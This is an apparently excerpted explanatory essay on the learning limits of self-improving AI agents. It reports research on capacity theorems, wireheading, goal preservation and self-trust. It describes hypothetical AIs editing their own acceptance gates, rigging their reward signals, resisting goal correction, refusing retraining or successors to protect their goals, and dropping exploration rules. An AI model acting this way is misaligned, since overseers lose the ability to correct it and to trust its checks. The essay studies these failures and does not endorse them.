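An AI that has learned from narrow data may still learn well once it gets better data. But a self-improving AI can also rewrite how it learns, and an edit that raises its current score could make it worse at learning later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) prove a theorem about when such edits become dangerous in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. The conflict between improving the score and preserving the ability to learn got its name from an earlier version of their paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025).

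### A guarantee for every kind of data

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that its AI's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best predictor the AI could have chosen. The strictest guarantee is a number of training patients that is enough for any population, provided new patients come from the same population. If such a number exists for every margin and every confidence level below 100%, learning theorists call the problem PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable.

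Whether the number exists depends on the capacity, or VC dimension, of the AI's hypothesis class. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every rule of the form "diseased if the blood marker is above some cutoff". Moving the cutoff can give any single patient either label. But with two patients, no cutoff can label the one with the lower marker diseased and the other healthy, so the capacity is 1.

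A class that can fit any labels gives the AI no way to generalise. Suppose there are 200 equally common types of patient, the class can label them in every possible way, and the AI has seen 100 patients. At least 100 types are still unseen, and the data are consistent with every way of labelling them. If coin flips had decided the true labels, the AI would get half of the unseen types wrong on average, for an overall error of at least 25%. So for at least one possible labelling, the AI's average error is at least 25%. The same is true after a million patients if there are two million equally common types and the class can label them in every possible way.

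With a capacity of *K* and *n* examples, a predictor's error on the examples will probably be close to its true error. The gap is at most about

*ε* = √((*K* + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ *n*)

where *δ* is the chance that this fails. The exact bound multiplies the right-hand side by a constant, and the calculations below set it to 1.

### What the agent can reach

Wang, Dorchen and Jin divide an agent into five parts that it might modify, and analyse them one at a time:

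| What the agent changes | Example in the hospital AI | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A different optimizer | Cannot restore a guarantee lost to unlimited capacity |
| Representation | A new feature, such as the order of symptoms | Can add predictors |
| Architecture | More layers or new connections | Can add predictors |
| Substrate | A computer with less memory | Can remove the guarantee if memory is too small |
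| Metacognition | The rule for accepting edits | Decides which other edits are possible |

In this model, the agent edits itself only if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility, the score it is trying to maximise. This rule is adapted from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it finds a suitable proof. The agent's reachable family is the set of all predictors available to any version of itself that such edits could produce.

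By Theorem 1, the PAC guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the reachable family has finite capacity. If the capacity is at most *K*, the formula above covers every version at once, so the same number of examples is enough however the agent rewrites itself. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a set of twice as many points that the family can label in every possible way, and the argument about the 200 patient types applies.

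Low capacity in each version doesn't guarantee that the AI can still learn. Suppose an AI always holds one rule, a finite list of the patient types it considers diseased. A single rule can't label anything in two ways, so every version has capacity zero. But if the AI can replace its list with any other, the lists together can label any number of types in every possible way. The 2025 paper stated the condition for each version separately, and the published proof corrects this by applying it to all the versions together.

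### Ten patients and a growing polynomial

Polynomials show how an agent could lose its ability to learn through a series of reasonable steps. Ten patients have blood marker levels of 1 to 10, and those above 5.5 have the disease. The lab mislabelled the patient at level 3 as diseased and the one at level 8 as healthy. The AI predicts disease wherever a polynomial in the marker level is positive. As the marker rises, a polynomial of degree *n* can switch between the two predictions at most *n* times, and the capacity of this class is *n* + 1.

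| Highest degree allowed | Capacity | Mistakes on the ten patients | Error on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 20% |

The last column assumes that new patients are spread evenly over the same range, that their labels are correct, and that the AI puts each switch midway between two patients. Degree 2 does no better on the ten patients than degree 1, and degree 4 does no better than degree 3. After degree 1, every improvement on the ten patients makes the AI worse at diagnosing anyone else, because it is learning the lab's mistakes.

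More data won't fix this if the AI keeps raising the degree until it matches every label. With 1,000 patients and a fifth of the labels wrong at random, it would need a degree of about 320. Each mislabelled patient would mislead it about anyone with a similar marker level, so it would misdiagnose about a fifth of new patients however many it studied. It would have learned something, since guessing would be wrong half the time, but a simple cutoff would be almost perfect.

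Unlike an AI that changes too little, this one changes in response to every new patient, including the mislabelled ones, so it never settles on a pattern that holds for the other patients.

The theorem alone doesn't show that an AI will behave like this. To prove that it will, Wang, Dorchen and Jin assume that its utility includes a bonus for capacity. Adding a degree then always raises utility, even after the AI has stopped making mistakes on its data, so capacity grows without limit. Few developers would choose such a reward. An AI rewarded only for fitting its data would stop at degree 5 in the example and resume when new mistakes appeared. Its capacity would then grow roughly in step with its data, so *K* ÷ *n* in the formula would never shrink towards zero, which is still a problem. But an AI that tested its edits on patients it hadn't trained on would probably notice that degree 3 was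 worse than degree 1.

### When the memory is too small

An agent can also lose the guarantee by rewriting itself to use less memory. Cutoffs on whole numbers have a capacity of 1, so an ordinary computer can learn them easily, but Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a learner with a fixed amount of memory can't learn every such cutoff.

Suppose the hospital AI keeps only one byte of memory between patients to cut costs. A byte has 256 states, so the AI can end its training with one of at most 256 rules. Each marker level gets a pattern of 256 answers, one from each rule. There are infinitely many levels but only finitely many patterns, so every rule must give the same answer for some two levels, *a* and *b*. If the true cutoff lies between them, and half of the patients are at *a* and half at *b*, the AI will be wrong half the time even after a billion patients.

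No real computer has unlimited memory, so by this standard none can learn every cutoff. This matters little in practice, because storing any cutoff up to a million takes only 20 bits. The danger is that an agent will limit its memory to what its present work requires. If every cutoff it has needed so far was below 100, seven bits would look sufficient and would save memory, but the agent could not learn larger cutoffs if the hospital later introduced a test with a wider range. Moving to a different general-purpose computer without such a limit would not cause this loss, because one general-purpose computer can simulate another.

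### The two-gate rule

To keep an agent within its guarantee, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose that every edit should pass two gates. The capacity gate accepts an edit only if the new version stays inside a fixed family with a capacity of at most *K*. The validation gate compares the old and new versions on examples that neither has trained on, and requires

error of new version ≤ error of old version − (2*ε* + *τ*)

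where *τ* is the true improvement that the designers want from each edit. The rule subtracts *ε* twice because the old version may be better than it looks by that much, and the new one worse.

With a capacity of 100, 10,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, *ε* is √(103 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.10. An edit must therefore reduce the measured error by more than 0.20, for instance from 40% to below 20%. If the designers also want a true gain of at least 0.05, the measured gain has to be about 0.25.

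This leaves room for very few edits. Suppose the best predictor under the cap would lower the AI's error rate by 0.3. Each accepted edit must lower it by at least 0.05, so at most six can pass. If the AI reuses the same validation examples, only one can pass, because the total measured improvement can exceed the true 0.3 by at most 2*ε*. That limits it to 0.503, and two edits would need 0.506. The Darwin Gödel Machine's entire gain on its coding test was also 0.3, so a gate with these numbers would have allowed at most one step of it.

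With more data, the gate can accept smaller gains. Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.02 takes about a million validation examples. The cap can also rise with the data. If *K* is the square root of the number of examples, going from 10,000 examples to a million raises the cap from 100 to 1,000 and still reduces *ε* from 0.10 to 0.03. The agent can then keep growing, though it has a separate guarantee for each amount of data rather than one for all of them.

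Passing both gates doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best predictor under the cap. The published proof compares the final predictor only with others in the class where the agent ended up. An agent can satisfy the rule and still stop in a poor class if every route out of it offers gains too small to pass.

Asking for some margin makes sense, though, because an agent that accepts every apparent gain will sometimes keep an edit that scored well only by chance. *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* used repeated runs and shuffled task orders to re-test agents that improve by updating their memories. The agents' self-improvement loops amplified the noise in the evaluations instead of averaging it out, and much of the reported gain had depended on the original order of the tasks.

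### Guarding the gate

The two-gate rule fails if the AI can edit the gates. Suppose the cap is 100 and the AI finds an edit with a capacity of 150 that scores much better on its current patients. Raising the cap to 150 would then look like an improvement, and so would the next increase. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore require that the AI either can't change the rule or can change it only in ways that keep the AI inside the same capped family. People must also set the cap and the margins before they look at the validation data. If someone adjusts them until a favourite edit passes, the calculation no longer holds without fresh data.

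Capping the capacity of each part of the agent separately may not be enough, because edits to its architecture, tools and memory can combine to give it more flexibility than any of them would alone. The cap has to cover all the parts together, and nobody yet has a practical way to calculate their combined capacity.

Protecting the gate also means that the agent can't improve it. If the designers set the cap too low for a problem that turns out to be complicated, the agent can't represent the answer until they raise the cap. This is a mild form of lock-in that people would have chosen deliberately.

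### A small test of the rule

The 2025 paper tested the rule on simulated data, with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and more than a third of the labels flipped. An agent could raise the degree of a polynomial up to 30. Under the two-gate rule, it accepted a few early edits and then stopped. Agents under looser rules went on adding degrees and did worse on new data. One of these looser rules allowed any increase in capacity that didn't raise the training error.

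These results show the expected overfitting, but they are weak support for the rule as a practical method. The researchers set the constant in the formula to 0.10. With a constant of 1 and their cap of 31, an edit would have needed an improvement of about 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so none could have passed. The cap itself may have had no effect, because 31 is also the capacity of a one-variable polynomial of degree 30, the highest degree available. If so, the validation gate accounts for the whole difference in results, and ordinary testing on held-out data might have done nearly as well.

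Modern networks would need far more validation examples. One standard estimate of a network's capacity grows like *W* log *W*, where *W* is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, this comes to about 20 billion, so reducing *ε* to 0.10 would take about two trillion validation examples. Yet developers routinely train networks of this size that work well on new data, which suggests that capacity is the wrong thing to measure.

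### Learning without a guarantee in advance

A system can lose its PAC guarantee and still learn, because that guarantee has to hold for the worst possible population. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study learning when the population stays fixed while the learner collects more examples. They assume that the learner's class contains predictors with errors as close to zero as desired. Under mild technical conditions, every such class, even one with infinite capacity, then has a learning method whose expected error approaches zero as the examples accumulate. There may be no way to know in advance how many examples this will take.

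One of their examples can be retold as a hospital with infinitely many wards, where ward 1 has one bed, ward 2 has two, and so on. An infection is confined to one ward but can affect any combination of its beds. The capacity is infinite because, for any number of beds, some ward has that many, and any combination of them could be infected. No fixed number of observations is enough for every ward, since the infected one might have a trillion beds. But once the AI sees one infected bed, it knows which ward is infected, and only finitely many combinations remain. From then on, its error falls exponentially.

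The set of polynomials of all degrees also has infinite capacity and no PAC guarantee. Beigy explains in the lecture slides *Nonuniform learnability* that it is still learnable in a weaker sense. The number of examples needed depends on how complicated the true answer is, which the learner doesn't know beforehand.

The method for doing this is structural risk minimisation, which adds a penalty for capacity to the error on the training data. A simplified version of the score is

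share of mistakes + √(capacity ÷ number of patients)

For the ten patients above, degree 0 scores 0.82, degree 1 scores 0.65, degree 3 scores 0.73 and degree 5 scores 0.77. The AI chooses the lowest score, so it picks the simple cutoff (degree 1) and treats the two odd patients as probable errors. But if degree 3 kept making 10 percentage points fewer mistakes than degree 1 as more patients arrived, the AI would switch to it after about 35 patients.

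An agent that chose its predictors this way could keep expanding its class forever and still learn. The theorem would apply to it, and no single guarantee would hold for all populations, but calling the agent unable to learn would be misleading.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that large neural networks succeed for a similar reason. They can represent a huge range of predictors but are biased toward simple ones, a tendency he calls a soft inductive bias. On three problems, he found that a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that increased with each degree did at least as well as both a 2nd-degree polynomial and an ordinary 15th-degree one, at every amount of data he tested. With the same kind of penalty, a 150th-degree polynomial fit both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well, even though it was flexible enough to fit pure noise perfectly.

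Wilson also describes an older guarantee that leaves capacity out. Before seeing the data, give every predictor a prior probability *P*, with simpler ones getting more. Then, with probability 1 − *δ*,

true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/*P*) + log(1/*δ*)) ÷ 2*n*)

A predictor that compresses to 1,000 bits can have a *P* of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, its true error is then at most about 0.06 above its training error, however many other predictors the AI could have chosen. Like a PAC guarantee, this bound holds for every population, but the AI knows how tight it is only after learning a predictor. A gate based on compressed size could let an agent grow much larger than a gate based on capacity would, provided the predictors it learned stayed simple.

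Wang, Dorchen and Jin reply that one very large model may generalise well, but an agent which keeps expanding will build up risk that no preference for simplicity can reliably offset. They don't prove this, and it isn't obvious why the number of expansions should matter if the preference survives each one. An agent could, however, edit the preference itself. In the ten-patient example, deleting the penalty reduces the mistakes on the AI's own data from two to none, so a careless agent would count the deletion as progress. Similarly, in the weight decay tests described earlier, the setting that looked best after pretraining produced the less adaptable model. A self-improving AI is therefore in more danger from edits that remove its preference for simple answers than from growth alone.

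The theorem also does not show that the damage is permanent, although Wang, Dorchen and Jin have described it as irreversible. An AI that has reached degree 320 can go back to degree 1 if it still has its data and its rule for accepting edits allows this. A bonus for capacity would prevent the return, because moving to a smaller class would lower the AI's utility.

### Staying open to correction

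Most safety tests check how an AI behaves now. If the AI can rewrite the way it learns, good behaviour today doesn't show that people will be able to correct it next year. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) therefore argue that a safe agent must also remain teachable, meaning that after any edits it is allowed to make, new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions. A correction should carry over to new cases too. For example, an AI told that it missed kidney disease in one patient should get better at spotting it in others.

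An agent could lose the ability to learn from corrections without any wish to resist them. It might delete concepts that its current task doesn't need, reduce the weight it gives to corrections, or adopt a rule that rejects edits that would make it easier to correct. The weight on corrections could shrink gradually. Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and each edit lowers the weight on corrections by 10% because they interfere with the reward. After 50 edits, a correction has about 0.5% of its original effect. The agent still runs its update procedure every time someone corrects it, and it may be getting better at its task.

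Theorem 1 gives this argument less support than the position paper suggests, because it concerns agents that become too flexible, while all three of these failures make an agent more rigid. An agent that deletes concepts has lower capacity, so it would pass the capacity gate. The validation gate might not stop it either, if the validation examples came from the task that no longer needed those concepts.

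The two ideas meet where a very flexible agent can absorb a few corrections as special cases, much as the polynomial bent to fit two mislabelled patients. If doctors correct the hospital AI on twenty kidney patients, it might memorise those twenty and treat everyone else as before. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call this the statistical exhaustion of feedback. Whether it happens depends on both the agent's capacity and its preference for simple explanations, as with the polynomials.

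In their own small experiment on teachability, they trained a classifier on artificial data, stopping one copy early and letting another continue until the sum of its learning rates was 2.4 times as large. Both copies classified about 92% of ordinary test examples correctly. The gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the copy that stopped early and 0.058 for the other. The researchers then gave both copies the same corrections and tested them on similar cases they hadn't seen. The first copy improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The corrections therefore helped the second copy about 12% less, but the uncertainty on each figure was more than 0.003, so the difference could easily be chance. Neither copy rewrote its own learning method. The experiment shows that a loss of teachability could be measured, but the research on plasticity is much better evidence that it occurs.

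The recommendations don't depend on the theorem. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest giving an agent a fixed set of corrections after each round of edits and measuring how far their effect spreads. They would reject any edits that bring the result below a set minimum. They would also reserve some of the agent's adjustable parts for corrections, so that ordinary training couldn't use them up. They accept that this may reduce performance somewhat. Testing against a minimum would catch the deleted concepts that a cap on capacity misses, at least for the corrections included in the test.

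Despite the paper's title, its argument allows that an agent's present behaviour matters too, since a teachable agent can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. A teachable agent can also learn the wrong lesson: if twenty well-founded corrections can change how the hospital AI treats kidney patients, twenty forged ones might do the same. A test of teachability should therefore include some false corrections with little evidence behind them, and check that the agent gives them less weight than the sound ones.

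## Might a self-improving AI choose to stop learning or improving?

An AI that deletes a concept to save memory can accidentally lose some of its ability to learn. An AI could also choose to stop learning or improving if it finds an easier way to get its reward, expects an improved version of itself to pursue the wrong goals, cannot prove that a change is safe, or wants to avoid information that could alter its goals.

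### The robot that paid itself

Eubanks (2012), in *Is Intelligence Self-Limiting?*, tells a story about 0x2A, a robot that mines asteroids and can redesign its own hardware and software. It is motivated by an internal reward that goes up with the amount and quality of the ore, and down with damage and energy use. As the robot learns about its own design, it finds loopholes that bring the same reward for less ore. Eventually it learns to write numbers straight into the inputs of the reward calculation. Mining is then a waste of effort and the robot no longer needs the machinery for it, so it removes one part of itself after another until nothing functional remains.

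This is a case of wireheading, in which an agent satisfies its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) traces the name to rats that neglected eating so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

Eubanks reasons that designers, or evolution, motivate a system through signals about how well it is doing. Once the system can understand and redesign itself, it can change those signals. A rational system will prefer to do this because it gives the same internal result as real work with less effort. He therefore conjectures that each upgrade carries some risk of a fatal decline, and that no intelligence can last above the level at which it outwits its own motivation. He calls this ceiling the Frontier of Occam, after the principle of preferring the simplest solution. His human examples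 are modest, such as artificial sweeteners and contraception, and he says the argument is far from a mathematical proof.

A risk at every upgrade doesn't by itself limit how far a system can improve. If the risk were always 5%, a system would have about an 8% chance of getting through fifty upgrades. But if the risk started at 5% and halved each time, the system would have a 90% chance of getting through any number of them. Eubanks's argument requires the risk to stay high as the system gets smarter, but a smarter system might be better at avoiding it.

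Arold (2021) makes a similar argument about biology in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*. He asks why only one species evolved humanlike intelligence when flight evolved several times, and suggests that the social and emotional complexity such intelligence requires also harms the animals that have it. Capuchin monkeys, for example, are clever toolmakers, but their main cause of death is fighting with other capuchins. Intelligence can also lead animals to use up the resources it helps them get. On some islands in Thailand, macaques with stone tools have severely depleted the shellfish they eat. Arold presents this as speculation, and much of it concerns genes, mental illness and life in groups, which an AI may not share. The point about overusing resources would apply to AI most easily.

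### Which agents would take the shortcut?

Eubanks's robot cheats because it cares about an internal signal. A year before his essay, Ring and Orseau asked in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* which kinds of agent would do this. They gave four idealized agents, all variants of AIXI, a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

A reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward it observes, would set the box to show the highest possible reward. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would show itself whatever counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its next observation would feed itself something easy to predict. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, would avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

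The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be its probability that the box works, and *r* the average reward it expects without using a working box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box earns at least *P* per step. Not using it earns at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), so the agent will use the box once

*P* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will therefore switch by the time it is 67% sure, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. A higher honest reward only delays the switch, because the agent can become sure enough by exploring.

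Cheating in this way doesn't always end learning. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations with made-up ones, which blinds them. The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone, and it has a reason to do so if something could destroy it. Suppose a cheating robot with no sensors has a 1% chance of being destroyed at each step, and one that keeps its sensors has a 0.1% chance. The first will collect its false reward for about 100 steps on average, and the second for about 1,000. Unless 0x2A were very short-sighted, it would have good reason to keep the parts that protect it.

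Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best strategy for such a reinforcement learner is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. That agent learns about threats but may stop exploring. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent never takes that action again. If the environment later became harmless, the agent wouldn't find out, much like an agent with a dogmatic prior.

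### A signal and what it measures

An agent can avoid the delusion box if its goal refers to the world rather than to its observations. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he values their state as he understands it. A false view of them as contented would make it harder for him to look after them.

One of his formal examples amounts to guessing whether a lamp will be on or off. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the lamp will guess right on three of every four steps and half the time on the remaining one, for an average score of 0.875. The agent can also block its view and choose what it sees instead.

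| What earns a point | Score if it watches the lamp | Score if it chooses what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| The guess matches what the agent sees | 0.875 | 1 |
| The guess matches the real lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent in the second row has to work out the state of the real lamp from its observations, so it has a reason to keep them accurate. If it fooled itself, it would have to guess the lamp's state and would do worse. Hibbard calls this kind of score a model-based utility function, because the agent calculates it from a model of the world that it has learned.

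He demonstrates the idea with two small examples but doesn't prove that it works in general. The designers have to describe what they care about in a way that lets the agent find it in its own model, and that model has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

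Hibbard also mentions an exception. If the world is completely predictable and the agent has learned an accurate model of it, more observations won't improve its score, so it has no reason to keep observing. This matters for lock-in because an AI that wrongly believed it had reached this point would also stop observing, and would miss the evidence of its mistake.

### Judging the future by present goals

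An agent that can't gain by fooling its senses might still rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The program can type a command instead of a move to replace its goal with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

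Whether a self-improving AI would choose to stop learning or improving depends on how it values the future. Suppose an AI wins 60% of its games now and would win 10% if it no longer cared about winning. It values each game at 90% of the one before, so all future games together are worth ten present ones.

| Type of agent | Which goal scores the future | Whose moves it expects | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
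|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Present or future self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its future self | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because its future self will be satisfied with anything. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now, so it sees no difference and might change its goal by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would play badly after the change, which is a loss by its present standard.

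Hibbard proved that a realistic agent won't change its goal if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later showed that even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every version it turns into will act optimally by the original goal in the situations it actually reaches. It may still make changes that leave its behaviour essentially the same, such as running faster. A realistic agent needs to be cautious only about changes that would make it worse at its present goal, so it doesn't need the general caution about self-change that Eubanks thought would prevent both wireheading and runaway improvement.

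The theorem assumes the agent knows what each modification will do. Real systems would have to learn this, and a wrong prediction could make a realistic agent behave like an ignorant one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* conjectures that below a critical level of self-modelling, an AI's attempts to improve itself accumulate errors and its performance stalls or falls.

A realistic agent may still use the delusion box. If the chess program's goal is to receive a high reward, it will keep that goal, but it may alter the chessboard software to get the reward without winning. To avoid cheating either this way or by changing its goal, an agent needs a goal about the world and must judge its future self by that goal.

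Eubanks's argument therefore applies to some designs, not to intelligence in general. Predicting which design training will produce is harder, because a system trained with rewards may come to value something that accompanied the reward rather than the reward itself.

### Would an AI fear its successor?

A realistic agent that can't be sure an improved version will keep its goal has a reason not to improve itself. Salib (2024) builds an argument on this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Many people worry that highly capable AI will have goals that conflict with human ones, and will seek power and resources to achieve them. Salib points out that a capable AI could, for the same reasons, threaten the weaker AI that made it.

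Copying the reward function into the successor wouldn't solve this. Suppose training rewarded the first AI for making paper clips, and it came to value bending metal. It trains a better AI with the same reward, and the new AI discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and comes to value casting. The second AI makes more clips, but the first would want the metal bent instead. Something similar happened in an experiment where researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, including the half that were useless.

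Salib thinks an AI would become able to recognise this danger first, then to improve itself, and last to give a successor the goals it wants. His reasons are that most people can understand the danger, and that nobody has yet managed to control a successor's goals. If he is right, an AI able to improve itself would hold back until it could control its successor's goals. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Rapid progress since 2024 doesn't test this prediction, because people still largely decide whether to train the next model.

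An AI that fears a bad outcome may still do better by building a successor than by refusing. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it refuses, while a successor would achieve 100 with the right goal and none with the wrong one. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of the right goal is above 10%. If a successor with the wrong goal would do harm worth −50 units, the chance has to be above 40%. But an AI that expected its owners to replace it soon, and so to achieve only 1 unit, would accept a chance of just over 1% if a successor with the wrong goal would do no harm. Salib's argument works best for a secure AI that already achieves most of what it wants.

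Critics also reply that many improvements carry little risk. An AI could run on faster chips, collect better data, or replace a slow routine with a faster one that it can prove gives the same answers. Salib answers that building better hardware could require a semiconductor factory, which people would notice, but this doesn't apply to an AI that rents more computers. He also argues that thinking much faster might itself lead to new priorities. That is possible, but a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change a system's goals.

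Another reply is that simple goals should be easier to preserve than complicated ones. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips can check whether a successor shares its goal more easily than one whose goal is to respect everything people value. Self-restraint would then be most common among the AIs people have least reason to worry about. This advantage may be small for neural networks, though, because even a simple learned goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody can read reliably.

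If Salib is right, an AI might refuse ordinary learning too. Retraining on new data changes the same weights that hold its goals, and he counts the retrained AI as a successor. But the AI could still keep notes and look things up, and it would have a strong reason to study how goals change, since learning to preserve its goals would let it improve safely.

### Can a system trust its own proofs?

A proof that a change is safe would remove this fear. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, mentioned earlier, to work in this way. It starts with a program for solving problems, and with axioms that describe its own hardware and software, what it knows about its environment, and its goal. A second program searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that

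expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The value of continuing to search already includes the value of any better rewrite the system might find later, so by its own axioms the system never switches too early. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a relaxed version that accepts a rewrite at least as good as continuing.

A self-improving AI that uses a proof searcher to find improvements can choose to stop improving. In *2006* (2007), his short history of AI, Schmidhuber notes that such an AI may destroy the proof searcher in a rewrite if it proves that this is best. That would make sense if the search used computing power and there was little left to find.

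A self-improving AI can also stop improving itself if it needs proof that each change would help. *Goedel Machines* explains that such a machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove, and that for some environments and goals it can never prove that any rewrite would help. A new method might succeed in ten thousand trials, but the machine can't adopt it unless its axioms let it turn those trials into a proof about expected utility. It would still run its original problem solver, which could go on learning from data.

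Self-trust is a particular difficulty. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor that will act on whatever it proves to be safe. To approve this successor in advance, the AI would like to prove that anything the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to vouch for its own reasoning. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows why it can't. For any statement *P*, if a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove

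if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true

then it can prove *P* itself.

The argument uses a sentence *S* that amounts to "if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose *S* has a proof. Then the system can prove that *S* has a proof, and combining the two proves *P*. The system assumes that *P* is true if *P* has a proof, so *P* is true. This shows that if *S* has a proof, then *P* is true, which is what *S* states. So *S* has a proof, and *P* follows. A system that assumed that all its own proofs were correct could therefore prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

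Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to chains of agents in 2013. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they showed that an agent can prove its successor's axioms consistent only if those axioms are weaker than its own. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle. For example, an AI might start with the axioms of arithmetic and ten more, each stating that the axioms before it are consistent. It could approve a successor with nine of the extra axioms, which could approve one with eight. After ten successors, no extra axioms would be left, and each later successor would have to give up some arithmetic.

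An AI can get around this problem in several ways. It can start with a longer chain of axioms, which postpones the problem. It can prove things about particular changes. For example, it doesn't need any general trust in its own proofs to show that a new sorting routine gives the same results in half the time. It can also prove that a change would raise expected utility, as the Gödel machine does, without proving that the successor reasons soundly. But if the successor will rewrite itself based on its own proofs, estimating its utility may require assuming something about how reliable those proofs are.

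The Löbian obstacle is a problem for an AI that requires proof before it acts, so another option is to accept high probability instead. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues designed an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and proved that it learns to trust its own future probabilities. People also act without proving that their reasoning is sound.

Less strict checks also have limits. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider any automatic check that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a new version. A new version could contain a copy of the check, run it on itself, and then do its job badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. The check would therefore either accept a bad version or reject a real improvement. Nor can a randomised check be right at least two-thirds of the time in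 every case.

Improvement can still continue. A stricter check, such as one that demands proof, can avoid every false approval and may still accept thousands of good changes, while missing others. Moser and colleagues also show that a reliable check is possible when the set of proposals is finite and the test is limited, but it is reliable only for the test score. Suppose a test follows the hospital AI's patients for 30 days, and each update improves their health by 1% during that time but worsens it by 2% afterwards. An AI that relied on this test would keep every update, and after ten of them the test score would be 10% higher and the patients' later health 18% worse.

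### Protecting a goal from new information

A stable goal normally gives an agent a reason to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower the expected success of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. Suppose treatment A helps 60% of patients, and treatment B is equally likely to help 80% or 20%. With no more information, the hospital AI should choose A. If a free study would first tell it how good B is, its expected success rate rises to 70%, because it is equally likely to choose B at 80% or A at 60%.

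This assumes that the AI will use the evidence to pursue the same goal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that training on the study also changes its goal, so that it achieves nothing by its present standard. The expected result is then 0.8 × 70%, or 56%, and the AI should refuse the study. The AI would break even if the chance of such a change were one in seven.

Everitt and colleagues describe a problem with their own realistic agents. If designers give such an agent a temporary goal and plan to replace that goal as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. For the same reason, it will resist designers who try to correct a badly chosen goal.

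It may also stop exploring. Say the hospital AI's designers make it give 5% of patients a treatment other than the one it thinks best. It believes its preferred treatment helps 80% of patients and the alternative 50%, so it expects exploring to lower its overall success rate by 1.5 percentage points, and deleting the exploration rule looks like an improvement. But if the alternative would in fact help 90%, deleting the rule removes the AI's best chance of finding out. A more patient AI would be less likely to make this mistake but, as in the bandit problem, could still make it.

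*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI will fix whatever it currently considers a flaw, and that it might replace its curiosity with a calculation of what information is worth. The calculation would waste less time, but it would be only as good as the beliefs it relied on. Curiosity sometimes leads a system to look where it expects to find nothing useful, which is how it could discover that those beliefs are wrong.

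New concepts can threaten a goal too. Suppose the hospital AI's goal is to reduce deaths from "flu", and it finds evidence that the cases recorded as flu are really two diseases. It then has to decide whether the goal covers both. The agent in Hibbard's framework would accept the new concept if it explained past observations better, because it chooses its model without considering the effect on its goal. But that agent can't switch off this kind of updating. A self-improving AI that could edit its own learning method might keep the old category to avoid deciding what its goal covers.

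One remedy is to make learning about the goal part of achieving it. The hospital AI could have the goal of doing what the doctors want, while being unsure what that is. If the right option scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and asking the doctors subtracts 0.1, then an AI with two equally likely options expects 0.5 from choosing without asking and 0.9 from asking first, because asking always leads to the right option. But once the AI is 95% sure what the doctors want, it expects 0.95 without asking and 0.9 with asking, so it stops asking. If it has become that sure by mistake, the doctors will have to correct it without being asked.

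## Would restarts, copies and successors prevent permanent lock-in?

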